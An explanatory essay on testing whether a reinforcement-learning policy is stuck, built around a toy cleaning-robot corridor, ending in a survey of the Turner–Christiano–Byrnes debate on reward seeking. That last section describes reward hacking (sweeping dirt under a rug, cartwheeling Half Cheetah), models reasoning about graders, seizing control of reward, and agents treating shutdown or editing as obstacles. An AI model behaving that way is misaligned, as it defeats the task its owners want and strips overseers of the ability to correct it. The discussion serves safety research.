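The robot's policy is not the best if any other behaviour earns a higher average return in the same house. A robot that flips a coin at every choice averages 10.875, more than the stuck robot's 10. But the coin-flipping robot's returns vary so much that the owner would need about 450 episodes before its average was two standard errors above 10.

Looking at the single best episode is quicker. Only the robot's own choices are random in the corridor house, so one return of 46 proves that some policy earns 46 every time. The coin-flipping robot produces such an episode once in 16 attempts on average. A script that always drives forward, or a person with a remote control, produces one on the first attempt.

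This test can reveal a stuck policy but can't rule one out. With nine corridor cells, the coin-flipping robot rarely reaches room B and averages less than 10, so the stuck robot outscores it. A script can also miss room B if its programmer assumed that only room A needed cleaning. Likewise, an owner who believes that room B is clean has no reason to steer the robot there.

### Training again from different seeds

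Researchers usually repeat training with several random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices. If the runs end at clearly different returns, the lower ones have fallen short of what is possible. If each run starts with a value of p drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and then follows the exact slope, about 28 per cent of runs end in room A. All five runs would end there in only about one in 600 sets of five runs.

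Agreement between runs is much weaker evidence, because every run can get stuck in the same place. With nine cells and a start at p = 0.5, every run begins below the threshold of 0.70, so every run that follows the exact slope ends in room A. The value-based robot that starts with estimates of 0 also settles in room A whatever happens in its first episode, so a hundred seeds would all fail in the same way. Conti and colleagues' reward-only humanoids likewise walked into the same enclosure in every run.

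Agreement between runs is more informative if the developer also varies the initial policy, the initial value estimates or the amount of exploration. If every run starts with estimates of 0, even a hundred runs test only one way of learning. The robot would find room B in a single run that started with estimates of 50.

### Starting episodes in unvisited places

The owner can carry the robot to a place it has never visited, start an episode there, and have it try other actions, either by acting at random or by training from that starting point. Just watching the robot follow its current policy is not enough. When the stuck robot starts in cell 3, it turns back and earns 7, which doesn't reveal that it could have earned 49.

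The choice of place matters a great deal. A robot that has learned to turn back, but acts at random 10 per cent of the time, reaches room B with the following frequency.

| Where the episode starts | Average number of episodes per trip to room B |
|---|---|
| Room A | 160,000 |
| Cell 1 | 8,000 |
| Cell 2 | 400 |
| Cell 3 | 20 |

If the owner starts the robot at the far end of the corridor, an afternoon is long enough to see it do something new, but an afternoon will probably not be enough if it starts just outside the door of room A. After the extra training, the owner puts the robot back in room A and measures its return again. A rise from 10 to 46 shows that the old policy was stuck.

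If the return doesn't rise, the cause may be the learning algorithm. Miani and colleagues compared training with and without spread-out starting points on two tasks with rare rewards, averaging ten runs of each method. On the versions that required the longest sequence of correct choices, spread-out starts greatly helped TRPO, a policy gradient method that limits the size of each update. REINFORCE, the simplest policy gradient method, earned no reward with either kind of start, so someone who tested only with REINFORCE could have wrongly concluded that there was no reward to find.

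### A few demonstrations and more training

Steering the robot through a demonstration trip gives a return of 46, which proves that its usual return of 10 is not the best possible. Further training then shows whether the robot can learn to make the trip without help. A value-based robot that replays the trip backward corrects all its estimates after one demonstration.

A robot with a single p needs demonstrations to make up a larger share of its training data. Suppose a batch contains one demonstration with four forward moves and some of the robot's own episodes, each with one decision to stay, and the robot sets p to the share of forward moves in the batch. With ten of its own episodes, p becomes 4/14, or about 0.29, and further training takes the robot to room B. With eleven, p becomes 4/15, or about 0.27, and further training takes it back to room A. In both cases its average return first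 drops from 10 to about 9.5, so an owner who stopped at that point might conclude that the demonstration had done harm.

A tester can conclude little from a failed attempt to teach the robot without varying the number of demonstrations. A successful attempt proves that the robot could earn more reward, but it does not show why the robot had been earning less, because a robot that learned the wrong goal would probably improve too.

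### The best episodes against the average

A training log may already contain evidence of a better policy. At p = 0.25, the robot's average return is about 9.5, but about 4 episodes in 1,000 return 46. The average alone doesn't reveal these episodes, but the owner can sort the log by return and find the trip to room B at the top.

The evidence disappears as the robot settles down. The table gives long-run averages for several fixed values of p.

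| p | Average return | Average of the best 5% of episodes | Chance that 1,000 episodes include a 46 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 9.51 | 12.8 | 98% |
| 0.1 | 9.78 | 10.1 | 9.5% |
| 0.05 | 9.90 | 10.0 | 0.6% |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 46 | 46 | 100% |

The gap between the best episode and the average is zero both for a robot that is completely stuck (p = 0, where both are 10) and for one that has nothing left to learn (p = 1, where both are 46).

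Berseth (2025), in *Is Exploration or Optimization the Problem for Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, turns this comparison into a general measure. It compares the learned policy's average return with the best experience the agent has generated, which Berseth estimates in three ways. The single best episode suits environments without randomness, where repeating the same actions gives the same result. For other environments, Berseth averages the best 5 per cent of either all episodes so far or recent ones. The recent version is fairer to the agent, which may no longer have access to its older episodes.

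To compare algorithms across tasks, Berseth divides the gap by the improvement that was available:

(best experience − learned policy) / (best experience − initial policy)

A value of 0 means the agent's policy matches its best experience, and 1 means it has learned nothing from that experience. If the corridor robot starts at p = 0.25, reaches room B a few times and then settles at p = 0, the value is (46 − 10)/(46 − 9.5), or about 0.99. This works only if the log still contains the early episodes, because the best 5 per cent of recent episodes would give a gap of zero. Even at p = 0.25, successful trips are so rare that averaging over the best 5 per cent of episodes gives a gap of 3.3 instead of 36.5. In a house without chance events, the owner should keep the single best episode from all of training.

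Berseth tested DQN and PPO, two widely used algorithms, on video games and simulated walking robots, with four seeds per experiment. The best experience was typically two to three times as good as the learned policy. On five Atari games chosen to represent the larger set, the normalised gap was about 0.68, so the learned policies achieved only about a third of the improvement the agents had already found. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game known for difficult exploration, the learned policy scored close to zero although the best 5 per cent of episodes scored much higher. There was almost no gap when a simulated robot learned to run, a task that standard algorithms already do well.

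Adding a novelty bonus raised the agents' returns but widened the gap, because the agents found better episodes faster than they learned to repeat them. Larger networks also widened it. Berseth concludes that these algorithms are often limited by how well they learn from good experience rather than by how well they explore.

That conclusion applies only to rewards the agents had already found. The measure leaves out any room that no episode reached, so a large gap in Atari games does not show that undiscovered rewards are rare. Berseth interprets a small gap as a sign that exploration limits performance, but the gap may also be small because the agent has already learned the best policy.

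A large gap can also come from luck. Suppose cleaning room A earns 15 when it is very dirty and 5 when it is nearly clean, and the two are equally likely. If there is nothing else to clean, no policy can average more than 10, yet the robot's best 5 per cent of episodes average 15. Berseth accounts for this by repeating the comparison in games without chance events, where large gaps remained. The robot's own random actions can also widen the gap. In a simplified version of the game *Breakout*, DQN came close to its best 5 per cent once Berseth switched off its random moves, so part of the gap had come from those moves rather than from a failure to learn.

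For language models, the difference between pass@k and pass@1 similarly shows which problems a model can solve occasionally but not reliably. It is equally uninformative about problems the model fails on every attempt.

### Certificates that bound the gap

All of these tests look for a better policy, whereas a policy certificate bounds how much better any policy could be. *Policy Certificates* (Dann, Li and colleagues, 2018) presents algorithms that output, before each episode, an upper bound on the current policy's optimality gap and a range that contains its average return.

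Their method for small problems counts how often the agent has tried each action in each state and records the average reward and the states that followed. It then plans backwards from the end of the episode twice. The first calculation adds a margin for uncertainty to every estimate, which gives an upper bound U on the best possible return. The second subtracts a margin, which gives a lower bound L on the return of the current policy. The margins shrink as the agent tries each action more often. The certificate is

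optimality gap ≤ U − L

and all the certificates hold at once with a probability that the designer chooses, such as 95 per cent.

A simplified version for the corridor house needs only a ceiling on returns. Suppose the designer knows that no episode can earn more than 50 and that every action always has the same result. The robot has cleaned room A and earned 10, but it has never left, so its upper bound for leaving is 50 and its certificate is 40, compared with a true gap of 36. If room B were empty, the certificate would still be 40, although the true gap would be 0. A large certificate therefore means that the data do not rule out a large loss, not that the robot must be stuck. In the original house, once the robot has tried every action in every place, the certificate for staying in room A falls to 36 and the certificate for going to room B falls to 0.

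Dann and colleagues' algorithms would not remain in room A, because they follow whichever policy has the highest upper bound. In a simulation with 10 states, 40 actions and five steps per episode, the researchers changed the mix of situations after two million episodes. Performance dropped suddenly, and the certificates rose with the hidden optimality gap, with a correlation of 0.94 between the certificates and the gap. Steier recommends using certificates to monitor a policy and running it only while its certified bound is below a chosen tolerance.

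The difficulty is the amount of data. For S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, with rewards between 0 and 1, Dann and colleagues prove that the number of episodes with a certificate above ε is at most of the order of

SAH²/ε² + S²AH³/ε

leaving out constants and logarithms. A house with 100 states, four actions and 50 steps per episode gives about five billion episodes for ε = 1, which is 2 per cent of the highest conceivable return. At ten minutes per episode, that is about 95,000 years. This is a worst-case limit, and certificates may shrink much faster in an easy house, but nobody can know in advance that the house is easy.

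The missing constants matter as well. Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026), in *Finite Constant Frontiers and Auditable Regret Certificates for Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a published rate does not reveal whether its multiplier is 3, 30 or 300. Their subject is tasks that run continuously without episodes, where guarantees usually limit regret, the total reward lost compared with the best policy. For UCRL2, an algorithm from 2010, the limit after T steps is

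34 × D × S × √(A × T × log(T/δ))

where D is the longest average time needed to get from one state to another and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. Since each reward is at most 1, nobody needs a theorem to know that regret is at most T. With 100 states, four actions, D = 50 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives a lower figure than T only after about four trillion steps. Shihab and colleagues improved the constant in the opposite kind of result, which states how much regret no algorithm can avoid. They did not claim a new constant for the upper limit because parts of the required proof remain open.

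Large problems need a neural network or another formula that shares information between states. Guarantees then require extra assumptions, for example that the formula can represent the best values exactly. Steier warns that applying such guarantees to an arbitrary neural network can create false confidence.

### Checking the values themselves

Value estimates are consistent if the value of each state equals the reward for the best action plus the value of the next state. The difference between the two is called the Bellman residual. If the policy's action gives exactly the estimated value in every state, and no other action gives more, the policy is optimal.

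The stuck robot's policy, checked with its true values, passes this check by a margin of 2 in room A and the first two cells but fails by 42 in cell 3.

To find that failure, the tester has to check cell 3 and know what lies beyond it. The policy would pass a check limited to room A, or to all the places the robot visits. If the tester has a complete map of a small house, a full check takes one comparison for each action in each state and shows whether the policy is stuck. If the state is a camera image, there are far too many possible images to check, and a sample of familiar ones leaves out the rooms the robot hasn't visited.

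Steier describes a related test for learned values. The tester collects episodes under a random or otherwise varied policy and fits value estimates to some of them, working backwards from the last step. The tester then measures the Bellman residuals on the rest. Residuals that grow towards the start of the episode suggest that the chosen formula cannot represent the intermediate values, while residuals that are large throughout suggest that it cannot represent the best values at all. This tests the formula rather than the policy. The stuck robot's own episodes are all identical, so using them would give residuals of zero.

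### Benchmarks with a known answer

The best possible return is unknown for most benchmarks. They rank algorithms against one another, so the winner may still be far from the optimum. In *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality*, Ouerdane, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) first choose a policy and its value, then construct a task for which these are provably optimal. The learner trains on the task without seeing the optimal policy or its value, and the tester measures exactly how far the learner's return falls below the optimum.

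A small example of their construction has one number as its state. Let s be a robot's distance from the point where it should stop, and a its speed command. The designer decides that the lowest possible total cost from s will be s² and that the best command will be a = −s. The construction then gives

rate of change of s = −s/2 + a

cost per unit of time = 2s² + a²

For any command a, the cost plus the rate of change of s² equals (a + s)², which is never negative and is zero only when a = −s. Any policy that brings the robot to its stopping point therefore has a total cost of at least the starting value of s². From s = 1, the best policy has a total cost of 1. A robot that always chooses a = 0 still drifts to the stopping point, but its total cost is 2, so its optimality gap is 1.

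Ouerdane and colleagues use the same principle for simulated robot arms, vehicles and quadrotors. They extend it to tasks where the best policy switches abruptly between actions and to tasks where the learner sees only part of the state. They again use the Bellman residual as the certificate, and check it by algebra where possible and otherwise numerically on a stated set of points.

These benchmarks measure how close a learning algorithm comes to the optimum on constructed tasks. They can't be used to find the optimum for a particular home, and an algorithm that controls a simulated arm almost perfectly may still miss a distant room. The deep-sea grid is closer to that problem. *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses it as a standard test in which the designer knows the best route and makes the grid larger until the algorithm fails. Of the algorithms it compares, only Bootstrap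 DQN still learned well on large grids. A developer could choose a grid about as deep as the longest unrewarded journey in the real task.

### Two houses that look the same

Some failures cannot be detected from the robot's data. Suppose two houses differ only in room B. In the first, finishing the house earns 50. In the second, room B is already clean and reaching it earns nothing, so the full trip returns −4. In both houses, a robot that never leaves room A cleans that room, receives 10 and finishes. Its data are therefore identical, even though its optimality gap is 36 in the first house and 0 in the second.

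Any test that uses only this record must give the same result in both houses, but the policy is stuck only in the first, so the test is wrong in one of them. Adding randomness to the test doesn't help. If it returns "stuck" with probability q, it misses the real failure with probability 1 − q and raises a false alarm with probability q. The two error rates add up to 1, as they would if the owner ignored the data and tossed a coin. Another million episodes in room A would not change this.

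Occasional trips help only if they reach room B. At p = 0.05, there is about a 6 per cent chance that 10,000 episodes include a complete trip. Before the first complete trip, the records from the two houses follow the same probabilities, so the error rates of any test that uses records of 10,000 episodes to tell the houses apart add up to at least 0.94.

Steier states the argument in general form for policies learned from stored data. If the data never include a state that the best policy would visit, they contain "exactly zero information" about what to do there. Besides the data, the owner needs a visit, a map or an assumption. Demonstrations and new starting points supply a visit, and a camera view through the door may be enough. A full check of the Bellman residual uses a map that includes the rewards. The certificate of 40 relied on the assumption that no return exceeds 50.

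Owners can reasonably expect a second room to need cleaning, but that expectation comes from what they know about other houses. An owner who believes there is a 90 per cent chance that room B is dirty should still believe so after reading the stuck robot's record.

An assumption of this kind can still justify a visit. Suppose the owner gives room B only a 1 per cent chance of being worth 50, and the robot will clean the house another 100 times. A wasted trip earns 14 less than staying in room A, while a successful one earns 36 more in each of the 100 episodes if the robot then repeats it. The average gain is 0.01 × 3,600 − 0.99 × 14, or about 22, so the trip is worth making once unless it could cause damage.

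### The order in which to run the tests

Before training the robot, a developer can use benchmarks whose optimum is known to choose an algorithm. During training, the program should record the best return so far and the number of visits to each place. The developer can read these records afterwards, and check the code for a missing exploration step, without running more episodes.

The next test should be to drive the robot once to the largest unvisited area on the map, either by steering it or with a simple script. In the corridor house, this takes one episode and shows whether the policy is stuck. Random behaviour is worth trying only when the journey is short. Further training after a demonstration or from new starting points takes longer, and someone has to move the robot. Repeating the whole training several times usually takes the most resources, so it should come near the end. The repeated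 runs should use different initial estimates and exploration settings as well as different seeds.

A complete map or an accurate simulator changes this order. If the number of states is small enough, the full Bellman check needs no episodes and should come before any test on the real robot. Certificates are practical only in similarly small problems, and only if the developer built the learning algorithm to produce them.

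Once a test repeatedly produces a higher return than the robot's own, the owner can stop testing and look for the cause. If no test does, the owner should record which places and behaviours the tests covered, because the robot may still be missing a reward somewhere else.

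## Whether local optimality makes AI systems safer or more dangerous

In the example so far, room B contains work that the owner wants done. Suppose instead that the corridor leads to a cupboard with a maintenance switch, and that pressing it gives the robot a reward of 1,000 and ends the episode. The best policy is then to leave the whole house dirty and press the switch, for a return of 996. A robot stuck in room A earns only 10, but it cleans the room, which its owner would much prefer.

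Some AI safety researchers argue that trained agents will usually miss rewards like those in the cleaning robot's unvisited rooms, and so will not come to pursue reward for its own sake. Others expect agents to find such rewards as training improves, and warn that the agents' behaviour could then change suddenly.

### A large reward that has no effect

If the robot goes on with the same probability p everywhere, its average return in this house is

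J(p) = 10 − 2p − 2p² − 2p³ + 992p⁴

The slope at p = 0 is −2, the same as in the original house, so never leaving room A is still a local maximum. A larger reward for the switch lowers the value of p above which gradient ascent takes the robot to the end of the corridor, but it does not change the slope at p = 0.

| Reward at the end of the corridor | Return for the full trip | The robot drifts back to room A below |
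|---|---|---|
| 50 | 46 | p ≈ 0.28 |
| 1,000 | 996 | p ≈ 0.08 |
| 1,000,000 | 999,996 | p ≈ 0.008 |

A robot that knew the map and used dynamic programming would make the full trip in all three cases.

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, draws the same contrast with an example about a drug that would be extremely rewarding but is on the other side of the world. Value iteration, a form of dynamic programming, repeatedly updates the value of each state from the values of its neighbours. The drug's high value spreads back to the agent's current state, and after enough updates the agent sets off to take the drug. People's brains also learn from reward, but people need not make the journey, because they have never had the experience that would teach them to want the drug.

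### Turner's argument

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, uses the example to argue that reinforcement learning will not generally produce "reward optimizers", which he defines as agents that reliably prefer getting reward without completing the task to completing it without reward. The definition concerns what an agent chooses, so an agent could meet it without any internal idea of reward.

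The argument starts from what reward does during training. When a robot is rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin, the learning algorithm strengthens whatever led to that action, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. If the robot wasn't considering the reward when it acted, there is no obvious reason why the update would make it interested in reward. Turner originally wrote that reward reinforces the computations that came before it, but withdrew this as a general claim in November 2022. The revised claim is that reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations.

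Experiments support this premise. The humanoids that Conti and colleagues trained on reward alone never learned to walk around the enclosure, because they had no successful detours to learn from. The premise is exact for the corridor robot with a separate probability for each place. It is only approximate for a neural network, which shares parameters between situations, so an update for one action can also change the probability of actions the agent has never tried.

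Turner next argues that the theorems guaranteeing an optimal policy will not apply to real agents, because they assume that the agent tries every action. A real agent that did this would soon destroy itself, so designers will not build agents that explore this way. The premise that agents do not try everything has good support. Even in a simulator, where mistakes do no damage, PPO found no reward in a billion frames of the shelf task described earlier.

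Turner argues that training selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. This is his reply to the common objection that training selects agents that get a lot of reward, so it should favour agents that want reward. If an agent gets a reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours reaching the goal and reaching red objects just as much as it favours getting reward. In a real example, the CoinRun agent was rewarded for reaching coins but learned to move right.

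Turner also compares training with evolution, which selected for genetic fitness without producing people whose main aim is to spread their genes. The example shows that selecting for something need not produce an agent that pursues it. It is weak evidence of how often trained AI systems will pursue reward, because it is only one case and evolution differs from gradient ascent in many ways.

### When no exploration is needed

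Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, disputed several of these steps in the comments on *Reward is not the optimization target*. Christiano argued that if a system understands the world well, choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded will tend to get it more reward than trying to complete the task. Gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, adjusts their parameters to lower a measure of error called the loss. A model's lower loss is a strong reason to expect training to find it over another model, even without proof that it will.

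Christiano's other main objection was that the agent may not need to explore. Designers rarely reward exactly what they want, so reward and task completion differ slightly even in ordinary training.

The corridor house shows how much this matters. Suppose the robot can also sweep the dirt in room A under a rug, where its camera cannot see it. The reward program counts the room as clean, and the robot saves some effort, so it earns 10.5 instead of 10. If it chooses the rug with probability q and otherwise cleans properly, its average return is

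J(q) = 10 + 0.5q

The slope is +0.5 for every q, so gradient ascent leads to the rug from any starting point. A value-based robot that acts at random 10 per cent of the time, choosing with equal probability among cleaning, sweeping and leaving, tries the rug about once in 30 episodes and reaches the switch about once in 240,000. Being stuck in room A therefore protects the owner from the switch but not from the rug.

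A robot that has learned the rug trick is not yet a reward optimizer in Turner's sense, since it might clean properly in a house without rugs. Christiano's objection also requires that many small flaws in the reward favour a general habit of working out what will be rewarded over a separate trick for each flaw. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, gave the example of an AI trained on human ratings, which can almost always do slightly better by considering which answer will get the highest rating. Finnveden found Turner's view more plausible when the reward matches the task almost perfectly until the AI can seize control of the reward itself.

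Steve Byrnes, a researcher who studies reinforcement learning in brains and machines, replied to Finnveden that training does not always produce the policy with slightly higher reward. Developers often use regularization, which penalises some solutions during training, for example because they are complex, and this can favour a policy that earns a little less. Neither side offered measurements, so the discussion did not settle how large a flaw must be before it changes what an agent pursues.

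Christiano also thought the comparison with evolution was weak, because human brains seem to do much more than search for behaviour that earns reward, and people do have a fairly strong desire for healthy grandchildren. Richard Ngo had earlier made a point similar to Turner's, but he thought Turner had stated it far too strongly and overestimated how many researchers made the mistake.

### Data that the agent selects

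Turner accepted that a model's lower loss might be a good argument that training should find it, but replied that this argument leaves out the steps training takes to reach the model. In reinforcement learning, those steps depend on data that the agent's behaviour selects.

Turner's example is an agent that has learned to collect raspberries for a reward of 1 and now faces a maze containing a blueberry worth 100. If the agent's habits never take it into the maze, its training data will never include the blueberry, so training will not make it more likely to go there. Turner added that an agent with enough foresight might avoid experiences that would change its goals.

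The commenter jacob_cannell replied that this combination of abilities would be strange, because an agent that could foresee how the blueberry would change it could also foresee the reward of 100 and would pursue it. The commenter was willing to bet that EfficientZero, an algorithm that plans with a learned model of its environment, would take the blueberry, but did not report a test.

Turner replied that foreseeing a change does not require knowing about reward. People noticed that vices become habits long before they knew that brains have reward circuits, and many avoid vices for that reason.

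Which side is right depends on how an agent scores its plans. If it adds up the rewards it predicts and correctly predicts a reward of 100 in the maze, it will go in. But many planning agents look only a limited number of steps ahead, then use learned values to judge the position they would reach. Those values come from past experience, so an agent that has only collected raspberries may assign the maze a low value even if it could work out what lies inside. The corridor robot has the same problem when it searches two steps ahead, because its learned value for the position it would reach is based on turning back from there.

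### Agents that choose what to explore

Byrnes agreed with Turner that incomplete exploration matters, but claimed only that an agent will not necessarily try to maximise reward. An agent that explored perfectly would at some point drop an anvil on its own head to see what happened, so designers would presumably build a capable agent to look ahead and decide which experiments are worth trying. That foresight could keep the agent from ever learning to seek reward for its own sake, just as it lets a person decide not to try cocaine.

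Byrnes did not present this as a safety plan. It would be good if agents could permanently avoid seizing control of their own reward, but bad if they fixed their goals before those goals were exactly what the programmers wanted.

*"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2025) develops the second concern. It responds to a paper by David Silver and Richard Sutton, who predict that future AI will learn mainly from its own experience. Byrnes shares that prediction but rejects their suggestion to keep such agents under control by adjusting the reward in response to user feedback.

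The 2025 post describes drug avoidance as a case of goal misgeneralization. The brain's reward system would rate the drug highly, but people plan with learned values, which rate it badly, so they avoid it. Some people go further and take naltrexone, a medicine for opioid addiction, in effect editing their reward system to match their values.

Avoiding addiction seems admirable because people judge it from the agent's side. A programmer who wrote the reward is in the position of the reward system, and would find it hard to predict what goals an agent that behaved this way would end up with. If the agent has a harmful goal, the programmer may need it to have new experiences so that training can correct it. Training can also respond to a harmful plan only after the agent has carried it out, which is too late if the first such plan is irreversible.

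Incomplete exploration is an unreliable safeguard because it keeps the robot from crossing the corridor whether the far end holds a switch the owner would want it to avoid or a room the owner wants cleaned. If the robot had to cross the corridor to fetch help in a fire, the stuck robot would fail to learn this too, even if the owner offered a reward of 1,000 for it.

The argument that AI systems would avoid drugs still rests mainly on an analogy with people. People have social ties, warnings from others and brains shaped by evolution, and they also become addicted fairly often. No participant in the debate reported an experiment in which an AI agent foresaw a rewarding experience and declined it to protect its goals.

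### Which algorithms the argument covers

In September 2023, Turner added a note limiting the post to model-free policy gradient methods such as PPO and REINFORCE, which do not plan with a learned model of the environment. Turner had already acknowledged one extreme exception, the theoretical agent AIXI, which plans over all computable environments and maximises reward by definition. Turner does not think real training approaches AIXI as it improves.

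The restriction leaves out many systems that matter to the debate. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on the forum LessWrong, cites the writer Gwern's argument, against Turner, that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. It asks for proofs or experiments showing which ones. One commenter replies that people plan with a model of the world at least some of the time, especially for important decisions, and argues that any highly capable AI would do the same. The commenter expects such systems to maximise reward even more than people do, unless their designers take great care to prevent it.

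In the house with the switch, a policy gradient robot that starts in room A may never find the switch. A planner with a complete map finds it before taking a step. A planner that has to learn its map from its own trips can plan a route to the switch only once the map includes it, but it does not need to have pressed the switch before.

### What pretraining changes

Turner imagines an agent that begins training with no thoughts about reward. One objection is that such thoughts might appear early and then get reinforced. Turner replied in 2022 by asking why an agent that puts away rubbish in a blue room would not start thinking about blue walls instead.

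That reply does not work for language models, because their pretraining text contains a great deal about rewards, tests and graders. From the first step of reinforcement learning, a pretrained model can think about how someone will grade its answer. Turner's original post did not analyse pretrained models. In 2025 Turner accepted that pretraining makes such thoughts possible early in training and that training on human ratings may well reinforce them.

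Training can reinforce a behavior that the model already tries occasionally. If a model considers the grader in one answer in a thousand, a batch of 10,000 answers contains about ten examples, and training can strengthen the habit if those answers earn more reward than the others.

*Physics of RL* (2026) uses a mathematical model to study when this habit would take over. Each answer the AI gives either involves reasoning about the reward or does not. The AI has a separate skill level for each kind of answer, and that skill improves faster the more often the AI uses it. What the AI learns in one environment, meaning one type of task, partly carries over to others.

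With a single environment, reasoning about reward comes to dominate if it starts with a large enough advantage in skill, or if its skill improves quickly enough to overtake the alternative. With many environments, it can dominate even if it is much rarer at the start, and the more varied the training, the rarer it can be. This requires that the advantage exists on average and carries over at least as well as ordinary skills do.

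A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose answers that consider the grader succeed 60 per cent of the time and all others 50 per cent. When the habit is rare, the time it needs to become common is roughly proportional to

1 / (starting frequency × advantage × number of environments)

if the habit carries over fully from one environment to the next. A habit ten times rarer would therefore take ten times as long to spread, or the same time with ten times as many environments. Time matters because the other answers are improving too. If they reach 60 per cent first, the advantage disappears and the habit stops spreading. A trick that works in only one environment gets no help from the others.

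*Physics of RL* describes some of its own assumptions as strong and unrealistic. One is that when a model gets better at a task without reasoning about reward, the answers in which it does reason about reward don't improve. The post suggests testing its theory by training small language models in which researchers can set how often reasoning about reward occurs at the start and how much advantage it gives. Until someone does so, the link between varied training and reward-seeking remains a hypothesis. The existence of such reasoning is better established, because the post cites recorded cases in which it emerged unintentionally during real training.

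It is also hard to tell what a model that reasons about reward is pursuing. Researchers can ask it questions designed to test its honesty, to try to learn whether it values reward for its own sake or as a means to something else. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* (2026) describes a model that responded to nearly any such test with very long reasoning about the test's purpose. The model went through several layers of what the testers might want it to believe, and its reasoning could support almost any interpretation.

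Whether a model seeks reward doesn't determine whether it causes harm, though. In the discussion below *Physics of RL*, its author accepts that a reward-seeking model might behave well in new situations, for instance by predicting what a good grader would reward. Conversely, a robot that sweeps dirt under the rug harms its owner's interests even if it isn't seeking reward.

The starting point matters as well as the variety of tasks. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (2026) describes a "rich-get-richer" effect, in which the solution a model learns can depend on the strategies it happens to try first. Likewise, robots in the corridor house that start on opposite sides of p = 0.28 learn opposite behaviour. Geodesic therefore focuses on the state of a model just before heavy reinforcement learning begins. A developer who relied on this effect for safety would have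 to get the model well inside the safe region, because near the boundary a small change in its initial habits could lead to a very different result.

### Cartwheels

A system that behaves well only because its training is weak may behave differently when the training gets stronger. A clear published example comes from Half Cheetah, a simulated running robot that earns reward for moving forward quickly. Researchers had tested algorithms on it for years, and the best were close to the limit of what realistic running could achieve.

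Lambert, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *The importance of hyperparameter optimization for model-based reinforcement learning*, used automatic search to tune the settings of PETS, an existing algorithm that learns a model of the robot's movements and plans with it. The settings included how fast the model learns and how far ahead the algorithm plans. They left the reward and the robot unchanged. With some settings, the robot did continuous cartwheels instead of running, so fast that the simulator failed with a numerical error. The best settings produced about ten times the return of settings an expert had chosen by hand.

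Like the corridor robot, this robot had to go through a drop in return to learn this, because stumbling and falling over lower the return at first. Only a robot that has learned to turn a fall into a roll can go faster than a runner. Lambert and colleagues tuned the planner with a method that returned robots to an earlier version whenever their performance dropped. It reliably produced fast runners, most with scores of about 10,000, but no cartwheels, because it replaced the robots that fell. In a separate experiment that tuned the learned model, a similar method without this safeguard produced cartwheeling robots, and its five best reached about 50,000.

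This is direct evidence that a reward can look adequate for years because no algorithm has found a better way to exploit it. Good behaviour under a weak optimizer is therefore poor evidence that the reward is safe. The result does not show how often stronger training uncovers dangerous behaviour, since the cartwheels were harmless and occurred in one simulated robot.

Evidence from language models is more recent but less clear. In 2025 Byrnes saw a small but increasing amount of ruthless behaviour in models as developers used more reinforcement learning to improve reasoning. That fits the worry about stronger training, but it does not show that the models had escaped a local optimum, because reinforcement learning could also have made them do more often what they already did occasionally.

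### Why the change could be sudden

A gradual change would give developers time to react, but in the corridor house the change can be sudden. Suppose the robot knows the map and searches a fixed number of steps ahead, as in Koren and colleagues' method, before using its learned values.

| Steps searched ahead | Estimated value of leaving room A | What the robot does | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | Cleans room A | 10 |
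| 1 | 8 | Cleans room A | 10 |
| 2 | 8 | Cleans room A | 10 |
| 3 | 996 | Learns to press the switch | 996 |

A developer who tested the first three versions would see no trend. The fourth version has only slightly more computing power, but it leaves the house dirty.

Sudden jumps also happen in practice. Sun and colleagues trained a language model on unfamiliar puzzles, and after a long stretch of almost no success, it suddenly learned to solve them. The researchers wanted this behaviour, but the learning algorithm would have reinforced an unwanted behaviour in the same way if it had earned the same reward.

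More training can have the same effect without any change to the algorithm. If the robot continues with probability 0.05 at each choice, its chance of reaching the switch at least once is about 6 per cent in 10,000 episodes, 63 per cent in 160,000 and 99.8 per cent in a million. A thousand robots that share their experience would reach it after about 160 episodes each, on average. Safe behaviour by one robot in one home is therefore weak evidence that a fleet that learns together will be safe.

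Byrnes argues that the usual way of correcting agents will hide the danger for a while. Developers train an agent and change the reward or the environment if they dislike what it does. This works well today, but an agent that plans well enough will treat being switched off or edited as an obstacle to plan around. Byrnes expects such systems to become more useful and profitable for some time, then turn "rather sharply" into a threat to human existence. The argument rests on what skilled planning involves, and no experiment has tested the full sequence. Unlike the cartwheels example, it also depends on the agent having goals that conflict with its developers' wishes.

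A designer can instead make avoiding the switch the robot's best policy. With a discount factor below about 0.22, cleaning room A is worth more to the robot than the switch, so better optimization makes it more certain to stay away from the switch. But the limit depends on the size of the reward, and would have to be about ten times lower for a switch worth a million. At 0.22 the robot would also ignore room B in the original house. Byrnes makes a similar objection to MONA, a Google DeepMind technique that aims to prevent agents from using long-term strategies that people do not understand. Such strategies are also a large part of what makes a capable agent useful, and Byrnes thinks that very capable AI will probably need long-term goals.
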